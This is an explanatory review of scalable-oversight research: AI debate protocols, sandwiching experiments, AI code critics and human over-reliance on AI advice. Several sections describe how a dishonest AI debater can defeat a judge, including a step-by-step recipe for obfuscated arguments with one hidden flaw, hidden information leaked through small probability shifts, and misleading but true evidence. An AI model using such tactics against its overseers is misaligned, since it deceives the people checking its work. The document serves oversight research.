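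In the experiment, a simple image classifier stood in for human judgement. It guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and was right about 59% of the time. The AI had to take a majority vote over up to 67 million of these guesses about one image. The verifier typically had to check only 74 to 80 guesses, whatever the size of the vote. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling about as many guesses herself, without any proof from the AI. Rewinding would be more useful for work that processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

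Rewinding wouldn't help the engineer much with the claim that the 987 unlisted sections are all sound, because a random sample would probably miss a single defect. A truthful opponent that knew about the defect in section 700 could disprove the claim with one drilling.

### Learning to debate from verdicts

Even when a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. When one debater starts lying again, it wins.

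*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier theorems assume the debaters already know how the judge decides. In its model, the debaters have to learn this from her verdicts. In each round, the first debater proposes an answer to a new question, and both argue. The debaters then see the verdict but never the correct answer.

They found that rewarding the debaters simply for winning can fail to encourage the opponent to search for mistakes. When the first debater is right and argues well, the opponent loses whatever it says. In the worst case it loses every round, so if developers judge it by its worst case, an opponent that always gives in looks as good as one that searches for mistakes. In one example, when the opponent always gives in, the first debater has a one-quarter probability of repeating a wrong answer forever. If developers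 instead count only the losses that the opponent could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many rounds the debaters play.

Competition can still fail under this better rule. Lechner and colleagues constructed a case in which competing debaters get half the answers wrong in the worst case, while two debaters that cooperate to learn how the judge decides get at most one wrong. The case is artificial, so it doesn't show that competition usually fails. Cooperation also brings back the problem debate was supposed to solve, because the engineer would need to know that both AIs were cooperating to find the truth.

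A judge's wrong verdict can cause more than one wrong answer. In one example, a good strategy makes fewer than nine mistakes in total with a reliable judge. If the judge instead gives k wrong verdicts on average, every strategy gives at least 1.5k wrong answers on average. In harder cases, each wrong verdict can cause many more mistakes. A judge who is right 98% of the time may therefore train debaters that are right much less often.

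### A correct verdict can still mislead

A debater usually has several true arguments that would win, and it can choose among them for reasons other than winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this wins by choosing evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause, and the opponent had no reason to dispute it. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also blame the maintenance crew.

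Holland and colleagues studied doubly-efficient debate, where the planner states a probability at each step. Both sides estimate these probabilities from samples, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. This lets the planner shift each probability slightly in the same direction without affecting its chance of winning. Over many steps, the shifts can reveal one bit of hidden information, such as which of two explanations the planner favours.

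The amount revealed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. When K is 1, the proof allows shifts of up to 1/2,400, so revealing much would take millions of steps. A debater using ordinary language has far more freedom, because it can choose which facts to mention and in what order. Holland and colleagues proved that a debate can convey extra information but didn't test whether it misleads people.

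A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a run of steps for leaning consistently in one direction, even if each step is acceptable by itself. A longer run exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. This works when each statement can be compared with a correct value, but there is no obvious correct value for how often a planner should mention maintenance.

### What happens at the leaf of a plan

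If all the assumptions hold, the engineer has to know how to settle the last question in the debate and how to tell whether the debaters followed the rules. She doesn't need to know anything else about the subject. She may not even have to understand all the words. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof that ends with three statements both sides accept: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and a left adjoint is unique. The last disputed statement is that there is only one free functor. Someone who has never heard of functors can see that it follows. (Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on judges in this way.)

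Debate can also help her notice what a plan leaves out, if the question is broad enough. In a debate about whether the council should carry out the plan, the opponent can win by pointing out that the plan closes the road to the hospital. The opponent can also point out that 60 sections lean towards the river by an average of two millimetres. If the planner disputes the average, halving the disputed group of sections about six times narrows the disagreement to one recorded measurement, which she can look up.

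A debate about the groundwater forecast may not end in a fact the judge can look up. It might end on how much water will pass through one layer of clay under the wall during one hour of the ninth week. She can check that the planner's figure follows from its model of the soil, but the disagreement may be about whether the model is right. The doubly-efficient protocol would have her settle a disputed probability by taking many samples, but the ninth week will happen only once, after she has approved the plan.

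Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers a plan only if people could check its supporting argument step by step, given enough time. The debate then reaches the same conclusion as that long check would. If even the most careful reader would accept a false assumption about the clay, the judge will too.

If the debate comes down to a question of value, such as whether a lower risk of flooding justifies six weeks of closed streets, the engineer judging it can ask a sample of residents. But they would be responding to a one- or two-sentence description, and might answer differently after living with the closures or seeing the whole plan. The engineer's own beliefs can also affect the result. If she already thinks the clay is watertight, an honest opponent may lose because its argument starts from a fact that both AIs accept but she doesn't.

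Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and convinces her that the ignorance is justified. The opponent could then win by showing that nobody can forecast the groundwater well enough to rule out flooded cellars, unless the planner can show how to do it. The judge has to set a high standard for such arguments, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody can know. But if she accepts one about the groundwater, the council can ask for a plan that depends less on the forecast, such as one that requires measuring the water every day and stopping the digging if it rises. Two AIs could then debate whether the instructions would stop the digging in time, and more of that debate would end in questions she can settle.

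## What if nobody can find the flaw?

In the debate that led to section 700, the opponent knew at every halving which count was wrong. But an opponent can have good reason to think a total is wrong without knowing where the error is. Elizabeth Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI found that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose.

### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported on debates from late 2019 in which people played every role. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other used any means to defend a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more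 than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In early free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour couldn't reliably pick the right answer.

The team ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side had won, changed the rules and tried again. By the end of 2020, the rules had grown considerably:

| Problem | Rule that the researchers added |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Each round is about one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
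| It uses a vague phrase and later picks whichever meaning suits it | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement |
| It makes true claims that together suggest something false | The debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| It keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a few points to choose the next claim |
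| It says 99.99% when 98% is right, and usually looks more accurate | The score rewards accurate probabilities |

(Nobody can copy a person, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.)

One tactic still worked after all these changes. The dishonest debater gave a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument with so many parts that no participant can find the flaw, even if they suspect one. As far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

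### The halving stalls

Suppose again that the planner lists 37 defective sections when there are really 38. This time, suppose the opponent knows only how much water seeped through the whole wall during the last flood, and that it was more than 37 defective sections could have let through. The opponent then knows that the total is too low, but not which section is missing. The planner doesn't know either.

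The planner says that 15 of its 37 sections are in the first half of the wall and 22 in the second. The opponent has no reason to dispute one count rather than the other. If it guesses at each of the ten halvings, it has a 1-in-1,024 chance of reaching section 700. If it ends up at any other section, the crew drills there and finds what the planner described, so the planner wins.

The opponent could present the seepage measurement as an argument. But the planner can reply that this argument must also contain a mistake that the planner can't locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. An honest debater says that a reliable test shows the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one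 of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can then say that the proof of the test also has a flaw that it can't locate.

In that example, a judge might notice that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano agree, but they saw no such giveaway in the physics arguments.

They also give a recipe for making these arguments. Suppose the planner wants to defend the false claim that the cellars will stay dry. It picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the clay is more than two metres thick", and makes two claims:

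- The clay is more than two metres thick.
- If the clay is more than two metres thick, the cellars will stay dry.

If the cellars are going to flood, exactly one of these claims is false. (In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) The planner can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

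### Why silence proves so little

Irving recalled in his interview with 80,000 Hours that the liar in such a debate can say that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it. The opponent's silence is good evidence that the plan is sound if the opponent can usually find flaws. Suppose that half of all plans have a flaw. If the opponent finds flaws in 90% of flawed plans, its failure to name one lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 9%. If it finds them in only 5%, the chance falls only to about 49%. The engineer can't tell from the debate which figure applies, and the planner may have chosen its argument so that the opponent would rarely find a flaw.

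The 2019 rules treated any argument that the opponent couldn't refute as correct, so obfuscated arguments won. The opposite rule would reject an argument whenever the opponent insisted it had a flaw somewhere. A dishonest opponent could then defeat any long argument, however sound. Honest arguments in the physics debates were often long and fragile too. In two examples, the honest side had written out about 30 steps and was less than halfway through its argument. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to reach the right verdict.

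Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an unrefuted argument if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed that the arguments for many important decisions meet neither condition, partly because experts often know things from long experience. A physicist may see at once that an approach is wrong but need hundreds of steps to justify this to someone without her training.

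### The same problem without a debate

Amplification also relies on breaking a question into parts, though it has no opponent. Suppose the engineer asks copies of a model about each section, and the copy checking section 700 finds nothing unusual in that section's records. She combines the answers into "no other section is defective", which is wrong. If she trains the model on this answer, she teaches it to get the question wrong, even though it could have answered correctly when given the seepage measurement. Barnes wrote that people can't always tell a flawed tree of questions and answers from a good one without working through the whole tree.

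Irving said in 2026 that every method of scalable oversight would probably, though not certainly, run into this problem once AI systems work beyond the level that people can reliably supervise. His examples included constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles.

The doubly-efficient debate described earlier avoids the problem by having the planner write out every step, so the opponent can check each one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for the AI to write, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

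### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The planner becomes the "prover" and the opponent the "estimator":

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator states how likely it is to be true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into smaller ones.
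3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the larger claim with the estimator's earlier figure. If the figure was wrong in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
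6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the rules compare the verdict with the estimator's probability in the same way.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds count for more. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average if the estimator thinks its answer is likely true.

Suppose the planner claims to be right about all 1,024 sections and is wrong about one, but nobody knows which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of zero. It then gives each half of the wall a 50% chance of containing the error, each quarter 25%, and so on down to 1 in 1,024 for a single section. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing as the claim is divided. At the end, it can pick a section and say the estimator was too doubtful about it. If it picks at random, it gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024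 in the remaining case, which averages to zero. Under the older rules, the planner would almost always have won.

To prove that a good enough estimator exists for any prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. They slightly adjust the estimator's probabilities whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, and show that only a limited number of adjustments is necessary. Nobody can carry out this procedure because it uses the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. In the proof, the computation the estimator needs also grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

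### When one mistake changes the answer

A dishonest estimator can use the same figures against a true claim. Even if the planner is right about every section, the estimator can claim that there is one error and that it is equally likely to be in any section. The prover can then show only that the estimator was wrong by 1/1,024 about one section.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. A small ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend much on any one claim.

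For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all 60 studies to be right, a single error overturns it and ρ is 60.

With d levels of splitting, they prove two main results:

- **A truthful prover can win.** If it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable at each level, it can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
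- **A false answer doesn't pay.** For any prover that always answers wrongly, some estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep its average reward close to zero. This holds even if the argument is unstable.

These results mean that a prover does best by answering correctly on almost all questions, provided that stable arguments exist and the estimator adapts to the prover's strategy. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the first version's main theorem, which came from its definition of stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover loses. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but the council would still have a defective wall.

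When Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be right, and she didn't think it solved the examples from 2020. Irving agreed and added that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, because a much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. In 2026, he still said nobody had a good solution.

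### Picking a claim at random

Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that honesty is the better strategy on average over many questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler protocol that gives a guarantee for each question.

The planner splits its claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. The opponent calculates ρ from the way the smaller claims combine. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the planner loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the planner has to defend it. A person judges the final claim.

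If the planner's conclusion about the 90 studies is false, at least 15 of the 60 it cites must be wrong, so a random pick from the 60 has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. If the argument has three levels like this, a false conclusion leads to a false final claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average. After 191 debates, the judge has at least a 95% chance of having caught the planner. Checking everything would take her 729,000 judgements.

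The opponent only has to understand how the argument fits together. It doesn't need a view about which claims are false. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

However, the new protocol covers exactly the same questions as prover-estimator debate. For the claim that every section is sound, each halving has a ρ of 2, so ten halvings give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, judgements, and the engineer might as well inspect the whole wall. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than ρᵈ judgements if it can only ask people for verdicts. To do better, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts, or perhaps exploit the planner's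 own limits.

### Would a plan meet these conditions?

Some parts of a plan could probably survive a mistake in any one piece of the evidence for them. The groundwater forecast might, if soil samples, records of past excavations and a dye test each supported it. Brown-Cohen and Irving say in their summary that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they don't say how often people can find such evidence. Independence is also hard to judge. A thousand readings from one type of sensor are weak evidence if rust can make every sensor of that type give wrong readings.

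Other parts depend on every detail being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that for mathematical claims of this kind, the planner could supply proofs that a computer can check. This would work for the repair schedule, but such proofs can't settle whether an unlisted section is defective or whether the plan has other harmful effects.

The council can sometimes avoid this problem by asking for a different plan. Suppose the planner adds pumps that can handle the water from up to 20 missed defects. The town then floods only if at least 21 of the 987 unlisted sections are defective, which lowers ρ from 987 to 47. If the crew drills into 140 randomly chosen sections and finds them all sound, the engineer has at least 95% confidence that the pumps can handle the water. She also has to test the pumps, but she can do that before the river rises. Extra pumps cost money, and a planner can't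 add a similar safety margin to every part of a plan.

The experiments so far don't show whether either protocol would work on real plans. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) to take part in prover-estimator debates about long passages of text. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. The larger models didn't clearly improve either. The provers often split claims into subclaims that had little to do with the original claims. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, and they didn't test arguments with hidden flaws.

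Irving thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who study each case closely, and to require that they be right almost every time rather than slightly more often than a baseline. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested having debaters argue about whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the book's proof, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

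An experiment could use pairs of repair plans that are identical except for one planted flaw. When debating the flawed plan, both debaters would get evidence that something is wrong, but not where. When debating the sound plan, the opponent would falsely insist that there is a flaw. The researchers would count how many flawed plans the judges accept and how many sound ones they reject. They would then repeat the test with plans that can tolerate 5, 10 or 20 mistakes. They could also ask engineers to rewrite the rejected sound plans so that no single mistake would make them fail. If the engineers could rarely do this at a reasonable cost, the protocols would be safe to use but would approve few of the plans that a council needs.

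## Do people check better with AI help?

Whether an AI assistant makes someone a better checker depends partly on how people respond to its advice, so researchers have to test it on real people rather than rely on a mathematical proof. They need to know the right answers to score these tests, which is awkward because the method is meant for questions that people can't yet answer.

### Sandwiching

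In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help but no help from experts, and experts then mark the results. The non-experts can't be sure when the model is right. Everyone may be in that position with future systems, but here experts can catch the non-experts' mistakes.

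The council could test an assistant in this way by having its clerk judge repair plans with the assistant's help, then asking experienced engineers to grade her verdicts. If she did nearly as well as the engineers would, that would be some evidence that the assistant could also help them judge plans they couldn't judge alone.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version, using multiple-choice questions with known answers so that no experts were needed. One set of questions came from exams, many of them in specialised subjects. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could ask a language model anything they liked.

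| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The experiment was small: each human score was based on four people and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who did better alone than the model. They also showed people the right answer after each question, which nobody could do with a real oversight problem. People became more confident with the model's help, sometimes too confident. On the 84 exam questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

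In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reviewed people's conversations with the model. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, and people did best when they hadn't consulted it at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, though harder questions may simply have taken more messages.

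A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain. People who know 43% of the answers and guess among four options for the rest will score about 57%. If they instead accept the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, as this one was when simply asked, they will score about 76%. That is almost exactly what the participants achieved, and it doesn't require them to catch a single mistake by the model. (It does assume that the model is equally reliable on the questions they don't know.)

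The story questions are better evidence, because nobody knew those answers in advance. People asked the model for quotations, then searched the text for them. The engineer can do something similar with inspection records. She knows little about the groundwater forecast, so there "answer if I know, otherwise defer" means approving whatever the AI recommends.

### Real flaws and invented ones

An assistant can also criticise finished work instead of answering questions. OpenAI ran two early tests of this. The first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), asked people to find flaws in short summaries. Those who saw eight AI-written criticisms found about 50% more flaws, though many of the extra flaws were minor.

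People might have been accepting false criticisms, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of these summaries judged a similar share of the criticisms valid in both cases (73% and 71%).

The second test, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), used computer code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and then rated criticisms of those programs. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to the human ones 63% of the time.

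McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read its criticism agreed that the problem was serious 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" examples. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only examples in which it reported a problem. About three-quarters of its reports didn't convince the reviewer that anything was seriously wrong.

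CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. When it made more claims about a program, it was more likely to include both real bugs and invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter criticisms, but they didn't know which balance was best. People who edited CriticGPT's criticisms found about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own.

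Newer models find far more bugs, but developers still have to choose between catching more of them and getting fewer false alarms. OpenAI's Maja Trębacz described the company's code reviewer in a 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. If someone tells GPT-5 to list every possible issue, it finds more of the real ones, but a larger share of its list is false alarms. By the time of the talk, an AI was reviewing every code change in OpenAI's internal repositories, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. But Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment on her own code and realised only after an hour's work that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to judge such comments also struggled with code they didn't maintain.

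Suppose an assistant raises 40 objections to the flood-wall plan, of which four are valid (all figures are hypothetical). The engineer judges each objection correctly 90% of the time. On average, she will uphold 3.6 valid objections and 3.6 mistaken ones, so half of the objections she sends back to the planner will be mistaken. There is also a 34% chance that she will dismiss at least one valid objection.

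She needs some way to test each objection, even if she couldn't have found the flaws herself. "Section 700 has rusted inside" is easy to test, because a crew can drill into it. "The clay may let through more water than the plan assumes" is much harder, but she could ask the assistant what measurement would show that it was wrong about the clay.

### Sensing an error without explaining it

An assistant may also detect that something is wrong without being able to explain what. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower score. In the second, the model criticized each answer, people judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious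 criticism.

For the summaries, choosing answers by the model's scores gave better results than choosing them by its criticisms. The model could apparently detect problems it didn't put into words, and this gap was about the same for larger and smaller models. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading-comprehension questions, the criticisms worked better than the scores. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised the style of a careless writer. A suspicion like that can be accurate, but it doesn't give the engineer anything to check. She could still use it to decide which parts of the plan to inspect first.

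A checker can also make the opposite mistake and call work flawed for the wrong reason. Most earlier experiments couldn't detect this because they scored only the verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. For most of them, experts had marked or described the errors. A model has to say whether a solution is flawed and then identify the actual error. Part of the programming collection consists of arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but point to the wrong error.

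The study's eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, varied a good deal in performance. That makes the collections useful for sandwiching, because a model that is weak in one subject can act as the verifier for a stronger one. In the flood-wall case, a warning with the wrong reason could be worse than no warning. If the assistant correctly says the list is incomplete but names section 212 instead of section 700, the crew will drill into section 212 and find it sound. The engineer may then trust the plan more than before.

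### Showing the evidence or the verdict

Researchers say that people over-rely on an AI if they follow its wrong advice when they would have judged better on their own, and under-rely on it if they reject advice that is right. Bridgers explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that an improvement in average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because people may do better when the AI is right but worse than they would have alone when it is wrong.

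Bridgers and others at Google DeepMind tested what an assistant should show people to avoid this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. The assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

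The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When Jain and colleagues used people's votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

They then showed different groups different parts of the assistant's output. The most useful display for the uncertain sentences contained only search results and quotations. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this display were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly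 worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. (Showing people two AI arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt.)

The combined accuracy reached 91.3% with votes from people who had seen the quotations. Part of that gain may come from practice, because these votes came later and from the same pool of people. In an even later round, people without help had become much better at the task. The quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full display with the verdict and confidence score reduced it.

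Even at 91.3% accuracy, about 170 sentences had the wrong verdict. The AI was confident about roughly 125 of them, so no person's vote counted on those. An engineer who checks only the sections her AI assistant is unsure about would miss any defect in a section it confidently marks as sound.

A larger study found less benefit. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI models, and plans for AI agents. The majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of items, people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct source would have given 78% accuracy. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the two, but even the best rule in each setting did slightly worse,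 on average, than the better source alone.

They also tested two kinds of help. In one, the AI offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, it split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares people with and without help, in percentage points:

| Help | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
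|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (could be chance) |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Shi and colleagues caution that because they compared groups, they can't be sure the help caused these changes. If the effects are real, average accuracy becomes more misleading as AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same effects from offering three answers would raise people's average accuracy by about six points, even though people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

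The results for plans are the most relevant to the engineer. Without AI help, people recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With help, they recognised only 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help. They also recognised more of the safe plans, which suggests that the help made them more willing to approve plans.

Doing one's own research doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, then researched them online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, which made no overall difference. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. They already knew the AI's answer when they read the evidence, unlike the people in the Google DeepMind study who saw only quotations. The engineer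 could write down her own view of the wall before she opens the assistant's report.

### Explanations that persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a text conversation changed people's views on political issues. AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

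The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when claims were false. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other side had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship.

These conversations were about policy, and nobody had asked the participants to verify anything. An engineer with the inspection records in front of her might do better. But even if a long explanation convinces her, that is only weak evidence that it's correct. She could ask for the three or four claims the conclusion most depends on, with a record supporting each. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that shorter, slower messages persuade less, but they didn't test whether people then judge more accurately.

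The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. By then, the contractors would have finished the fourteen-week repair.

### When there is too much to review

Even careful reviewers need time to check work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer produced. By April 2026, the number of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%.

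The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that the reversal rate can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

The evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of code changes with no trace of AI, and that the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may depend more on who uses AI than on how people treat AI-written code.

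At OpenAI, Trębacz saw developers begin to rely on the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release. The reviewer and the AI that writes much of the code are parts of the same model, so they may miss the same mistakes.

### Testing the engineer and her assistant together

The engineer needs to know what the assistant's mistakes look like and whether she notices them in order to know when to distrust it. The council could test her with old repair plans, leaving a defective section off some of the repair lists and having the assistant defend the altered plans. If the test included 59 such errors and she caught them all, she could be 95% confident that she would miss fewer than 5% of similar errors.

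The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues warned that the bugs their contractors inserted differed from the mistakes models make naturally, and they didn't study bugs spread across many lines of a program. Similarly, catching a missing section in a list wouldn't show that she could notice a slight bias across 60 sections.

Almost all of these experiments also used questions whose answers somebody already knew. The agent plans in Shi and colleagues' study came with labels, and He and colleagues could observe only a few crude results of the code changes. No study had people approve a plan with AI help and then waited to see whether the plan achieved its purpose.

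Researchers could save time by using old plans with recorded outcomes, as long as the assistant hadn't learned those outcomes in training. But a bad plan can succeed by luck. If a flood high enough to expose a defect has a 5% chance each year, a defective repair has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years without trouble. A test that relied on ten-year records would count most defective repairs as successes.

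## Does debate help weaker judges in experiments?

An engineer with a single AI assistant has to catch its mistakes herself, but in a debate a second AI has an incentive to point them out. Researchers have been testing whether this helps since 2018, when Irving and colleagues had debaters help a limited judge classify images. In most later tests, two debaters each argue for one of two possible answers to a question, and the researchers count how often a judge picks the right one.

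### Making the judge weaker than the debaters

A debate experiment makes sense only if the judge alone would do worse on the question than the debaters. Some researchers create an information gap, in which the debaters read a long text and the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Others create a skill gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the judge is a smaller AI model or a person who doesn't know the subject.

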